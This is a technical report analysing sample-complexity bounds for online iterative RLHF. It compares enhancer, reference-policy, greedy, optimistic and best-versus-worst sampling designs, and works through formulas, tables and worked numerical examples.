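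Dividing by T gives an average shortfall of d/(γ√T), which falls to ε after d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons. The batch version needs the same number up to a logarithmic factor. With d = 10, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the one-at-a-time version would need about 260,000 comparisons and a new pair of policies after each one. The batch version would use 3.6 times as many comparisons but update the policies only 36 times, which makes it clearly preferable when each update requires training a language model.

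Theorem 4 also bounds regret when the enhancer's losses count. The enhancer's value is at most 2β · U below the main agent's, so its shortfall from the optimum is at most 3β · U, and the average shortfall of the two policies is at most 2β · U. The regret bound for the pair is twice the bound for the main agent alone, so it grows at the same rate.

Regret under a KL-regularized objective can grow more slowly than this √T rate. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) obtains regret that grows only with log T, and *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves guarantees without any exploration bonus.

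### Which guarantees need the enhancer's KL limit

The main agent's guarantee does not depend on the confidence set. The proof of Theorem 3 uses Lemma 4 only to show that restricting the enhancer to this set does not exclude π⋆. Without the restriction, the enhancer would search the whole policy class Π, which contains π⋆ by assumption, so the policy it chose would still be at least as uncertain as π⋆. The determinant argument requires only the bound on the length of z, so the same m and T would give the same result.

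The KL limit keeps the enhancer's regret from growing in proportion to T. Without the limit, the enhancer would always pick the most uncertain policy in the class, even when all the remaining uncertainties are tiny and that policy is clearly bad, so it could lose a fixed amount in every round.

The theorem doesn't capture one practical reason to limit the enhancer. An unlimited enhancer is more likely to produce responses much worse than the main agent's, and raters' choices between very unequal responses are predictable, so they provide little information. The proof uses γ to treat every comparison as the worst case, so its bound doesn't improve when a design avoids such pairs.

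### What the budget comes to

We can compute numbers from the formulas by setting the unspecified constants to one. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so ε = 0.1 is a tenth of the reward range.

| Features d | Weight bound B | Target ε | Comparisons per round | Rounds | Total comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 25,900 | 36 | 930,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 103,000 | 36 | 3.7 million |
| 20 | 1 | 0.1 | 51,700 | 90 | 4.7 million |
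| 10 | 5 | 0.1 | 22.6 million | 36 | 815 million |
| 4,096 | 1 | 0.1 | 10.6 million | 43,800 | 460 billion |

The first row assumes only ten features, and its total is already about two-thirds of the 1.4 million comparisons that Meta collected for LLaMA-2. The last row assumes 4,096, a common width for the final layer of a language model with seven or eight billion parameters, and requires too many comparisons to collect in practice. The theorem gives a worst-case upper bound, and a real reward may depend on far fewer directions than the layer has. Even so, the table is a reason not to use the formula to plan a labelling budget.

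The theorem defines the number of rounds, T, as the smallest whole number n with n ≥ d log n. Since log 1 = 0, n = 1 satisfies this for any d. But a single round with no earlier data would have π₀ as its main agent, and π₀ is not guaranteed to be good. The proof requires T to be large compared with d log T, so T must be meant as the smallest n from which the inequality always holds. With d = 10, it fails from n = 2 to n = 35 and holds from 36 on.

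Even that rule sets T slightly too low, because it doesn't involve ε. The determinant argument requires T of order d · log(1 + 4mT/(λd)), and the ratio m/λ grows as ε shrinks. For the first row, with δ = 0.05, this gives about 58 rounds. The difference is only logarithmic, so the Õ notation hides it, but a developer who repeatedly halves ε while keeping T at 36 will eventually lose the stated accuracy.

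The constants matter more. In the first row, with δ = 0.05 and the proof's one unnamed constant set to 1, the last line of the proof gives a bound of about 5ε, which is more than half the reward range. Reducing that bound to 0.1 takes roughly thirty times as many comparisons, or close to 30 million.

The slope γ is evaluated at B, but the assumptions allow reward differences of up to 2B, because two feature vectors of length 1 can differ by a vector of length 2. Unless something else rules out the larger differences, γ must be the slope at 2B for the proof to hold. For d = 10, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, this change raises the number of comparisons per round from 25,900 to about 91,000.

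### The price of large reward differences

The jump from 930,000 to 815 million comparisons in the table comes entirely from γ. For large B, 1/γ grows like exp(B), and the budget contains the square of 1/γ. B reflects how decisive the raters' preferences can be. A reward difference of 5 means that the better response wins 99.3% of the time, which is not unusual when one answer is correct and the other is wrong.

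Part of this growth reflects a real need for more labels when comparisons are lopsided. For a pair with reward difference Δ, each label carries p(1 − p) units of information about Δ, where p is the probability that the better response wins. This is also the slope of the logistic function at Δ. If every pair differs by 5, estimating the difference to a given precision takes about 38 times as many labels as for equally good responses. But the number of labels needed in this case grows as 1/γ, while the theorem's m grows as 1/γ². The bound is therefore looser than necessary when B is large, although a sharper one would still grow exponentially if all comparisons were this lopsided.

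Other analyses also have exponential factors. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) also treats a linear model, and its regret bound contains exp(2C + C/η), where C limits the size of the rewards. With C = 1 and η = 0.1, this is about 163,000. The exponential factor in Theorem 3 depends only on B, so it does not grow as η shrinks.

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) traces the problem to the choice of the second response. Labels reveal errors in predicted win probabilities, which the analysis converts to errors in reward by dividing by the slope of the logistic function at the reward difference. That slope is tiny when one response is much better than the other. If the second response comes from a weak policy, the first wins nearly every time, whether or not it is close to the best possible answer, so the labels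 provide little information about how to improve it.

They count Xiong and colleagues' design among those with this weakness. The criticism fits Option I, with its fixed reference policy, better than Option II, where the two policies should become more evenly matched as data accumulate. Even under Option II, the enhancer can be much worse than the main agent in early rounds, when uncertainty is large.

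The SE-POPO algorithm keeps the sampler, the policy that supplies the second response, fixed for an interval of many rounds. During the interval, it trains the first policy to win against the sampler as often as the optimal policy would, with an exploration bonus based on win probabilities instead of rewards. The trained policy then becomes the sampler for the next interval.

This works because of a lemma that converts win rates into rewards without the exponential factor. Let R be the range of the rewards (their R_max), y the first policy's response, y′ the sampler's response and y⋆ the best response. If y is better than y′ by at most 1 in reward, then

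r⋆(x, y⋆) − r⋆(x, y) ≤ 20R · [P(y⋆ beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

At the start, the condition fails for good responses, because the sampler is π₀ and can be worse than the best response by as much as R. But a weak sampler is easy to improve on. A policy that almost matches the optimal policy's win rate against it must be better than the sampler by a constant amount of reward. After about R intervals, the sampler is good enough for the lemma to apply. The total number of comparisons is

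Õ(d R⁷ log|ℛ|/ε²),

where |ℛ| is the number of candidate reward functions. For a finely spaced grid of d weights, log|ℛ| is itself proportional to d, so the dependence on d and ε is about the same as in Theorem 3.

The factor R⁷ is a clear improvement on 1/γ² only when preferences are very decisive. With all constants set to one, and with R in place of B in γ, R⁷ is larger than 1/γ² for moderate reward ranges, between about 2 and 6.6. At R = 5, R⁷ is about 78,000 and 1/γ² is about 23,000. At R = 10, R⁷ is almost fifty times smaller than 1/γ².

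SE-POPO's guarantee also can't simply replace Theorem 3. Chen and colleagues assume that the win probability is linear in features of the pair, but a logistic function of a linear reward generally isn't linear in those features. They also measure the shortfall in reward alone, without the KL penalty, and in their theorem the KL coefficient shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. This objective differs from that of someone who wants the policy to stay close to π₀ permanently.

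Chen and colleagues checked the mechanism in an ablation on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with iterative DPO. When both responses came from the current policy during training, the model after three rounds beat the starting model 91.2% of the time, compared with 89.4% when one response came from the starting model. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is small and comes from a single comparison. They put more weight on a larger difference in average reward. However, the averages printed for the third round favour drawing one response from the starting model. These two averages seem to have been swapped, since both the paper's discussion and its main results favour drawing both responses from the current policy.

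### What else the theorem assumes

Theorem 3 doesn't identify the good round, so the algorithm needs its final validation step. In the linear model, the developer can instead choose the main agent from the round with the lowest average enhancer uncertainty, without validation labels. That agent has the guarantee because the main agent's shortfall is at most about β times this uncertainty, which the developer already calculates in every round. Good rounds are not rare, since by the same averaging argument, more than half of the rounds have a term log(1 + m · (the average of U²)) no larger than twice the limit on that term's average across rounds. For a language model, the uncertainty is only a rough estimate, so a validation set remains the safer choice.

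The proof also assumes that both policies are computed exactly. If training leaves the main agent short of the maximum of Ĵ, the shortfall adds directly to the bound, and collecting more comparisons doesn't remove it. Errors in the enhancer are less serious. If the enhancer reaches only half of the maximum uncertainty, the bound doubles, but about four times as many comparisons make up for it. The proof works with any enhancer policy that is nearly as uncertain as the best candidate.

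The features φ must also capture everything the true reward depends on. Otherwise, the fitted reward has an error that more data will not reduce, and the determinant argument can imply low uncertainty about weights that describe the wrong function.

For nonlinear rewards, the analysis replaces d with a more general measure of complexity. In the linear model, U(z) is the largest possible difference between two weight vectors' predictions for a new pair, relative to the total difference between their predictions for past pairs. The same ratio can be defined for any class of reward functions. Eluder-type measures describe how often this ratio can be large in a sequence of comparisons, that is, how often functions whose predictions match on past pairs can still differ on the next one. For linear rewards with ten features, λ = 1 and feature differences of length at most 1, U(z) can exceed 0.5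 at most 228 times, however long the sequence.

Dong and colleagues restate the guarantee informally in these terms, with batches of size Õ(d_e/ε²) and Õ(d_e) rounds, where d_e is the complexity measure and equals d for linear rewards. Neither they nor Xiong and colleagues estimate d_e for a neural reward model, so a developer can't use the general version to set the batch size or number of rounds. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) removes the eluder dimension from a related bound for the Bradley–Terry model, but the bound still has a factor that equals exp(2/η) when η denotes the KL coefficient, or about 485 million at η = 0.1.

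The argument also extends beyond the Bradley–Terry model. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) lets the probability that one response beats another be any function in a given class, so preferences can form cycles. The main agent becomes the equilibrium of a KL-regularized game under the estimated preferences, and the enhancer again maximizes uncertainty relative to the main agent. A lemma parallel to Lemma 4 defines the confidence set, with β² = log(2T|𝒫|/δ)/m for a class of |𝒫| preference functions. This expression has no γ because the method estimates win probabilities directly, without converting them into rewards.

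## When the second policy has to explore

The guarantee for Option II needs no starting data, but it relies on an enhancer that nobody can compute exactly for a language model. Option I avoids that computation by drawing the second response from a fixed reference policy π_ref, usually π₀. Whether this is enough depends on how much good behaviour the existing data and π₀ already cover.

### Option I and the coverage condition

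Bounding the main agent's shortfall requires labels that determine how π¹ compares with the optimal policy π⋆. Option I splits this comparison into two parts, π⋆ against the reference policy π_ref and π_ref against π¹. Each online pair has one response from π¹ and one from π_ref, so the online data directly test the difference between those two policies, and the determinant argument behind Theorem 3 applies to it. The starting data have to determine the difference between π⋆ and π_ref, because no policy in the loop is guaranteed to produce the responses that π⋆ favours.

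Xiong and colleagues state this requirement as a coverage assumption. Let U_off be the relative uncertainty of π⋆ and π_ref under the starting dataset alone, with features averaged over prompts. They assume that

(mT)^(1−α) · U_off ≤ C

for a coverage constant C and an exponent α between 0 and 1, where mT is the number of online comparisons. When the offline and online datasets are of similar size, α is about 1/2 and the condition becomes U_off ≤ C/√(mT). The less often the starting data test the directions that separate π⋆ from π_ref, the larger C has to be.

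C depends on both the starting data and η, as the earlier example with 99 comparisons on detail and 3 on candour shows. Suppose π_ref is uniform over the three responses, the true weights are (0.5, 0.6), and there are 102 online comparisons, as many as in the starting data. At η = 0.5, C is about 0.7. If the starting data had 3 comparisons on detail and 99 on candour instead, C would be about 0.3, because π⋆ differs from π_ref mainly in candour. Lowering η to 0.1 with the original data raises C to 2.0, because a weaker restraint lets π⋆ move further from π_ref, so the same data covers it less well.

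Under this assumption, Theorem 2 guarantees that in at least one round the main agent's shortfall is at most about

√(d/(γ²m)) + β · C/√(mT),

minus a KL term like the one in Theorem 3. With the undivided matrix Σ, β is of order √d/γ up to logarithms. Setting each term to ε, with about d rounds, gives a total of

Õ((d² + d·C²)/(γ²ε²))

comparisons. Option II needs d²/(γ²ε²), so a fixed reference policy has the same rate as an exploring enhancer as long as C² is no larger than d. The paper prints the theorem in two forms, and the one that contains C has d² in place of d under the first square root. Taken literally, that would turn the d² in the total into d³, but the other form supports the smaller figure.

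Xiong and colleagues point out that LLaMA-2's 1.5 million offline comparisons and 1.4 million online ones support α ≈ 1/2. These counts don't determine C, which depends on what the comparisons tested. A developer also can't measure C in advance, because it involves π⋆.

If the starting data cover π⋆ this well, a developer could learn from them alone. Theorem 1 of the same paper covers that case, bounding the shortfall of a policy that penalizes uncertain rewards by 2β · U_off. That bound requires about d·C²/(γ²ε²) comparisons, with no d² term, so Theorem 2 doesn't prove that collecting more labels helps. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the form with C ignores all coverage from the online pairs, and their argument for collecting those pairs is qualitative. As π¹ approaches π⋆, pairs from π¹ and π_ref increasingly test the difference between π⋆ and π_ref, so C should shrink over the rounds.

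### How the KL penalty can speed up learning

In Theorems 2 and 3, the number of comparisons grows as 1/ε², the usual rate for bandit problems without a KL penalty. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) showed that the penalty can reduce this to 1/ε when ε is small. Like most later papers on the subject, it uses η for the inverse of the KL coefficient, so the formulas below are converted to this report's notation.

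The improvement comes from how the shortfall depends on errors in the reward. Let Δ be the estimated reward minus the true reward. The proof of Theorem 3 bounds the shortfall by a multiple of the error's size. But the shortfall also equals η · KL(π¹ ‖ π⋆), and both policies are Gibbs policies whose log-probabilities differ by Δ/η, up to a constant. KL divergence is quadratic for small differences, and the exact statement is

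J(π⋆) − J(π¹) ≤ (1/η) · E[Var(Δ)],

where the variance is over responses from a Gibbs policy for some reward between the estimate and the truth. In the three-response example at η = 0.5, underestimating the weight on candour by 0.5 cost the main agent 0.053. Underestimating it by 0.25 costs only 0.015. Squared errors fall in proportion to the number of labels, so the shortfall does too.

To exploit this, the 2024 paper uses two-stage sampling, which involves no enhancer:

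1. Draw both responses to each of m prompts from π₀, collect labels, fit the reward, and compute the Gibbs policy for it.
2. Draw both responses to each of n new prompts from that intermediate policy, collect labels, refit the reward on all m + n comparisons, and output the new Gibbs policy.

The required numbers, up to constants, are

m = e^B · D² · log(N/δ)/η² and n = e^B · log(N/δ)/(ηε).

B bounds the rewards, and N is the number of noticeably different reward functions in the class. D measures how well π₀ covers the possible responses. It is the smallest number such that, ignoring a constant shift for each prompt, any two reward functions' squared disagreement on any response is at most D² times their squared disagreement on π₀'s responses.

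The first stage reduces the reward error on every possible response to about η. The probabilities that the final and intermediate policies assign to any response are then within a constant factor of each other, so samples from the intermediate policy cover the responses the final policy will produce. Coverage therefore affects only the first stage, whose size doesn't depend on ε. In the bound for Option I, by contrast, C² multiplies 1/ε².

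Zhao and colleagues also proved a lower bound. For η below 1/4 and ε below 1/256, some problem requires at least on the order of log N · min(1/(ηε), 1/ε²) comparisons, whichever sampling rule the developer uses. The 1/(ηε) term is smaller only when ε is less than η, so a developer who uses η = 0.1 and wants a policy within 0.1 of the optimum gains nothing from the faster rate. With a target of 0.01, the faster rate reduces the number of comparisons by at most about a factor of ten.

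In the simulation, which had five responses per prompt and a uniform π₀, two-stage sampling ended much closer to the optimum than sampling from π₀ alone with the same number of comparisons. A uniform policy over five responses already has good coverage, so the simulation shows that the second stage helps but doesn't test what happens when π₀ rarely produces the best response.

### Optimistic and greedy sampling without a coverage condition

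Two results from 2025 obtain fast rates without assuming coverage. Zhao and colleagues used optimism, the standard principle for exploration in bandit problems. Their KL-UCB algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty to the estimated reward and samples from the Gibbs policy for the sum. Its regret after T rounds is at most of order

(1/η) · d_e · log(N·T),

where d_e is again the eluder dimension. This corresponds to about d_e · log N/(ηε) samples. However, the result is for absolute scores, where each response gets a noisy reward of its own. The paper remarks that known techniques would extend it to comparisons, but does not carry out the extension. Those techniques usually add the exponential factor in B that appears in the other bounds.

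*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* drops the bonus as well. In each round, one response comes from the Gibbs policy for the maximum-likelihood reward and the other from π₀. This is Option I with a batch of one, π_ref = π₀ and no starting dataset. The theorem bounds its regret by a constant times

exp(1/η) · d_e · log(N·T/δ).

The proof replaces the coverage assumption with a property of Gibbs policies. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a Gibbs policy gives every response between exp(−1/η) and exp(1/η) times its probability under π₀. So π₀ always covers the optimal policy, with a probability ratio of at most exp(1/η). This bound is 2.7 at η = 1, about 22,000 at η = 0.1, and about 485 million at η = 0.05.

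The same paper's offline theorem shows how quickly this grows. Getting within ε of the optimum with a dataset from π₀ requires (6/η) · exp(2/η + 1) · log(N/δ)/ε comparisons. The multiplier on log(N/δ)/ε is about 120 at η = 1 and about 79 billion at η = 0.1.

In simulations with six responses and rewards that were linear in known features, greedy sampling did almost as well as optimistic sampling, with slightly higher long-run regret. All runs used η = 1, where the exponential factor has the least effect, so they are weak evidence about the smaller values of η that language-model training uses.

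The table lists each sampling rule with its bound, omitting constants and most logarithmic factors. The entry for greedy sampling comes from dividing its regret bound by T.

| Method | Responses compared | Coverage needed | Samples for accuracy ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option I | Main agent and fixed π_ref | Starting data must cover π⋆ and π_ref | (d² + d·C²)/(γ²ε²) |
| Option II | Main agent and exploring enhancer | None | d²/(γ²ε²) |
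| Two-stage sampling | Two from π₀, later two from an intermediate policy | π₀ must cover every response | e^B · log N · (D²/η² + 1/(ηε)) |
| KL-UCB | None; one response from an optimistic policy gets a score | None | d_e · log N/(ηε) |
| Greedy sampling | Main agent and π₀ | None | exp(1/η) · d_e · log N/ε |

If we compare only the factors in η and ε, greedy sampling has a smaller bound than Option II when ε is below exp(−1/η). This threshold is 0.14 at η = 0.5, and a developer might want accuracy finer than that. It falls to 0.007 at η = 0.2 and 0.00005 at η = 0.1. The claim that greedy sampling suffices is compatible with the claim that exploration is necessary, because they are useful for different values of η.

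### When the best response is rare

A small example shows whether the exponential factor reflects a real difficulty or only a loose proof. Suppose a prompt has two kinds of response, A with reward 0 and B with reward 1, but π₀ produces B only once in 10,000 samples. B might be a correct but unusual way of solving a problem. The table shows, for different values of η, how often the optimal policy produces B and how much value a developer loses by staying with π₀.

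| η | Optimal probability of B | Value lost by keeping π₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00007 |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 69% | 0.116 |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 0.539 |

At η = 1, finding B helps very little. B is much better than A, but the penalty for producing it often is so large that the optimal policy hardly uses it. This changes near η = 0.11, where the reward difference of 1 equals η · log(10,000), the penalty for making a one-in-10,000 response common.

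Now let η be 0.1 and suppose the developer has no data. The estimated reward difference is zero, so the main agent equals π₀. Only about one pair in 5,000 contains both kinds of response, whether the second response comes from the main agent or from π₀. The other pairs provide no information, so the main agent stays 0.116 below the optimum for about 5,000 comparisons on average.

The first informative label may also be wrong, because B loses to A 27% of the time. When that happens, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the reward difference drops to its lower limit, −1, and the main agent then produces B with a probability of about 5 in a billion. If both responses come from the main agent, B will next appear after about 110 million comparisons. With the second response drawn from the fixed reference policy π₀, B still appears about once in 10,000 pairs, so later labels can correct the mistake.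 Using π₀ therefore protects against a wrong early label, although it doesn't speed up the search.

The waiting time also shows that the exponential factor comes from greedy sampling itself, so a better proof could not remove it. If the probability of B under π₀ is exp(−1/η), the optimal policy produces B half the time, and π₀ falls short of the optimal policy by about 0.69η. It takes exp(1/η)/2 comparisons on average to get the first informative pair. The expected regret up to that point is 0.35η · exp(1/η), or about 760 at η = 0.1.

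The same difficulty appears in the bound for two-stage sampling as the coverage coefficient D², which is about 2,500 in this example. With η = 0.1 and B = 1, the formula for the first stage gives around 680,000 comparisons, ignoring logarithms and constants. The second stage needs about 540 for ε = 0.05.

An exploring enhancer finds B in the first round, when the policy that gives B a 69% probability has a KL divergence of 0.57 from the main agent. That policy's uncertainty term is at least 0.69 because no data yet rule out a reward difference of 1. It therefore belongs to the confidence set, and it is the most uncertain policy available. About 69 of the first 100 pairs then compare A with B. With π₀ as the second policy, collecting that many informative labels would take hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

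This speed depends on the feature map having a direction that separates B from A, and on the developer being able to generate B on request. Both hold in the example, but neither is certain for a language model. An enhancer built from the main agent's own samples will also tend to miss responses that the main agent rarely generates. If it picks the best of eight samples at the start, B will be among them less than once in a thousand prompts.

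The calculation suggests a rough test for developers. A kind of response matters only if its reward advantage is at least about η · log(1/p), where p is its probability under π₀. With rewards between 0 and 1 and η = 0.1, developers can ignore kinds rarer than about one in 22,000, because even the optimal policy would seldom produce them. If features carry over between prompts, 1.4 million comparisons with π₀ as the second policy would include a one-in-22,000 kind about 64 times. With that many labels, a reward difference of 1 could be estimated with a standard error of about 0.3, which is enough to tell that B is better. With 50,000 comparisons, the same kind would appear about twice. At η = 0.05, the rarest kind that matters has a probability of one in 485 million, and no labelling budget would be large enough to find it by passive sampling.

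The test depends on the range of rewards divided by η, so η is informative only when the reward scale is known. The best KL coefficients reported for InstructGPT were around 0.01 and 0.02 on that project's reward scale.

How often π₀ misses good responses also varies by task. Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that its coverage is often good. In open-ended conversation, picking the best of several samples from π₀ is competitive with well-tuned PPO, and π₀ can solve a majority of mathematics problems given multiple attempts. If a few dozen samples from π₀ usually include a response that raters consider excellent, a fixed second policy is likely to be enough. Exploration could help on problems that π₀ never solves in thousands of attempts, but a practical enhancer also has the most trouble generating the missing response for those problems.

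### Which pairs optimistic methods compare

Deliberate exploration can also fail by comparing the wrong pairs. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) examined three methods that build optimism into the fit of the reward or policy. One of them, VPO, from *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, draws both responses from the current policy in each round. It then fits a reward that balances explaining the labels with making the best achievable value high relative to a fixed calibration policy. VPO needs the calibration policy because comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the reward.

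Their first counterexample has three responses with true rewards 1, 0 and 0. π₀ is uniform, and the calibration policy mostly produces the best response. With probability 4/9, the first pair doesn't contain the best response. The optimistic fit then gives the best response the lowest possible reward and at least one of the others the highest, because this maximizes the achievable value relative to the calibration policy. The next policy almost never produces the best response, so almost all of its comparisons are between the two bad ones, and these can't correct the fit.

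Li and Yan proved that if R/η is at least 3, where R is the largest reward the fit allows, then with probability at least 16% VPO stays at least 0.5 below the optimum for exp(R/η)/2 rounds. With R = 1 and η = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds. In this example, π₀ produces the best response a third of the time, so greedy sampling would find it almost immediately. The optimistic term causes the failure. The uncertainty is about how the two bad responses compare with the calibration policy, but VPO's pairs only compare those two responses with each other.

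An obvious fix is to draw the second response from the policy that defines the uncertainty. Li and Yan describe two methods as doing this with π₀. One is XPO, which adds optimism to DPO. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) presents it as the first practical exploration algorithm for RLHF with a guarantee for general function classes. Zhao and colleagues list its sample complexity as growing with 1/ε², with no coverage condition. Li and Yan object that the guarantees of all three methods also grow exponentially in quantities such as R/η.

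Their second counterexample targets the repaired sampling rule. π₀ nearly always produces a response with reward 0, while two rare responses, each with probability 1/κ, have rewards R and R − 2. Raters almost always prefer either rare response to the common one, so the labels show that both are good but not which is better. With probability at least 1/64, the policy remains at least 0.01 below the optimum for min(κ, exp(R)/2) rounds, which is 10,000 rounds when κ = 10,000 and R = 10.

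The construction behind this result requires a wide range of rewards, with R at least 2, and at R = 2 the failure lasts fewer than four rounds. The result therefore does not apply under Xiong and colleagues' assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1. When some responses are overwhelmingly better than others, greedy sampling has the same weakness as Option I, which Chen and colleagues' criticism of a weak second policy already covered.

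In round t, Li and Yan's alternative compares a response from the policy of round t − 1 with one from the policy of round t. The next optimistic fit uses the policy of round t as its calibration policy, so the pair in round t + 1 tests the difference that the fit was optimistic about. As the policies improve, both responses get better and the comparisons remain informative.

Up to a term that doesn't grow with T, the regret is at most

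κ^η · T^((η+1)/(η+2))

times a polynomial in the number of responses, R and log T. Here κ limits how strongly π₀ can disfavour a response that people clearly prefer. In the example with kinds A and B, κ would be about 10,000. At η = 0.1, κ^η is only 2.5 and the exponent on T is 0.52, close to the usual square root. At η = 1, κ^η is 10,000 and the exponent is 0.67. The bound is therefore strongest for small η, where the bound for greedy sampling is useless, and weakest where greedy sampling works well. Li and Yan conjecture that removing every exponential factor makes a slower rate in T unavoidable, but they have not proved it.

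The theorem covers a single prompt with a finite list of responses, and its bound grows at least as fast as the square of their number. A language model has far too many possible responses for the guarantee to apply directly. The sampling principle is more useful, and Option II already follows it because every pair tests the difference that made the enhancer worth choosing. A developer who replaces the enhancer with another source of optimism should check that the pairs still do this.

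### Preferences that no reward function explains

When preferences can form cycles, a KL-regularized game between two policies replaces the reward objective. Each policy is chosen to maximize its probability of producing the preferred response minus η times its KL divergence from π₀. The game has a unique equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy. A policy's shortfall is how far its value against the strongest opponent lies below the equilibrium value. According to *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, the guarantee in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* implies regret of order √T, but the enhancer for this game was too hard to compute even for a simulation with six responses. The simulation instead drew several responses from the main agent and used the winner of a tournament among them as the second response.

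The same paper proves that greedy sampling against π₀ achieves regret of order exp(1/η) · log T in this game too. The offline version is more demanding because its multiplier, which contains exp(8/η), is already about 95,000 at η = 1, compared with 120 under the Bradley–Terry model. Values of η are not comparable between the two objectives, since win probabilities vary less than rewards. In the example with kinds A and B, B beats A 73% of the time, so switching from A to B raises the win rate by 0.23 against any opponent but raises the reward by 1. At η = 0.1, the equilibrium policy produces B only 0.1% of the time, and searching for B becomes worthwhile only when η is near or below 0.025.

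## Approximating the design with the best and worst of several samples

In practice, developers replace the exploring enhancer with variants of the main agent that take little compute to sample from. None of the common variants measures relative uncertainty, so they explore only if the differences they produce happen to fall where there are few past comparisons.

### Four sources for the second response

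The second response can come from the same model at another point in its training. Xiong and colleagues report that Anthropic did this in its 2022 project. If PPO runs for two epochs, for example, one response comes from the checkpoint saved after the first epoch and the other from the checkpoint saved after the second. The second epoch raised the estimated reward, and human labels on these pairs show whether that extra optimization still helped. They don't provide information about kinds of response that neither checkpoint produces.

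Meta's Llama 2 project also changed the sampling temperature. A temperature T raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.7, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 69%, 26% and 5%, so the model chooses its most likely words more often. A temperature above 1 produces more rare responses and more mistakes. The change does not depend on reward, and the divergence it causes grows with the length of the response. A token with these three options adds about 0.023 at T = 0.7, so 200 such tokens add about 4.6.

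In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n responses from the main agent, scores them with a reward model, and uses the highest-scoring one as the enhancer's response. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, show that this response outscores a fresh sample from the main agent with probability n/(n + 1), which is 89% for n = 8. The KL divergence of the best-of-n policy from the main agent is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.20 for n = 8, regardless of response length. At η = 0.1, the KL penalty lowers the policy's estimated value by at most 0.12. The best-of-8 policy therefore meets the condition for the confidence set whenever the uncertainty in its reward relative to the main agent exceeds 0.12.

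Xiong and colleagues say that the actual divergence is usually far below this bound, while Gui and colleagues say that it nearly reaches the bound. Which claim holds depends on the prompt. When every individual response is rare, as with long text, the bound is nearly exact. But if the main agent already gives the best response 90% of the time, best-of-8 can only raise that rate to almost 100%, and the divergence is about 0.105. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, a 2024 paper, proposes an estimator of the divergence that uses the probability of the selected response, so it can distinguish the two cases.

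Best-versus-worst sampling replaces the main agent's response as well as the enhancer's. The developer draws n responses, ranks them with a reward model, and uses the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked responses as the pair.

### The procedure in *RLHF Workflow*

Dong and colleagues built a complete pipeline around best-versus-worst sampling and used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The developer supplies prompts, any existing preference data, a reward model trained in advance, and an even number n. Each round has five steps:

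1. Train the main agent with DPO on all the pairs collected so far, with π₀ as the reference policy.
2. Draw a batch of new prompts. For each one, sample n/2 responses from the main agent at temperature 1.0 and n/2 at temperature 0.7.
3. Score all n responses with the reward model.
4. Pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, and mark the first as preferred.
5. Drop the pair if its two responses are identical. Otherwise, add it to the data.

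Dong and colleagues ran three rounds with 20,000 prompts each and, as in the theoretical algorithm, used a validation set to choose which round's main agent to keep. Each DPO run lasted two epochs at η = 0.1. Starting each run from the previous round's weights halved the training time without any loss that they noticed.

The paper describes the method with n = 8 but reports generating 16 responses per prompt. Sampling eight responses at each of the two temperatures would explain both numbers, although the paper doesn't state this. Using n = 16 instead of n = 8 doubles the number of responses sampled per round, from 160,000 to 320,000, and also affects how much exploration the pairs provide.

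Dong and colleagues had also trained a preference model to predict which of two responses people would prefer. They ranked with a reward model instead because scoring 16 responses takes 16 evaluations, whereas comparing every pair takes 120. A numerical score also let them subtract a penalty for length, since early runs had produced much longer responses. They found the two models about equally accurate except on reasoning.

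Dropping pairs of identical responses loses nothing, because their feature difference is zero. Identical responses show that the main agent has concentrated on one answer, which can happen long before the data justify it. They don't imply that the uncertainty in that direction is already small, although Dong and colleagues say they do. In the earlier example, π₀ gave a better kind of response only once in 10,000 samples, so eight samples would almost always be of the common kind, even with no data on how the two kinds compare.

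### Other pipelines

The same research group changed the method for math problems that a model solves over several turns with a Python interpreter. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) draw 30 solutions per problem at temperature 1.0, 20 from the current model and 10 from the previous round's model. The first round has no previous model, so they use two checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning, taken after three epochs and after one. They then pair a random solution whose final answer is correct with a random one whose final answer is incorrect.

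With only two possible scores, all correct solutions tie for best and all incorrect ones tie for worst, so this amounts to best-versus-worst sampling with random tie-breaking. The labels differ in that they come from an answer key, so each one adds information about which solutions are right. Solutions with faulty reasoning can still be scored as correct, because models sometimes memorize an answer. Xiong, Shi and colleagues therefore discard solutions that reach the right answer straight after the interpreter reports an error in the code.

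Problems the model always solves or never solves produce no pair, so each round yields 15,000 to 20,000 pairs from 20,000 problems. If the model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, 30 samples include a correct solution 26% of the time. If it solves the problem in 0.1% of attempts, this falls to 3%. Drawing more samples therefore helps with hard problems, but not with those far beyond the current model.

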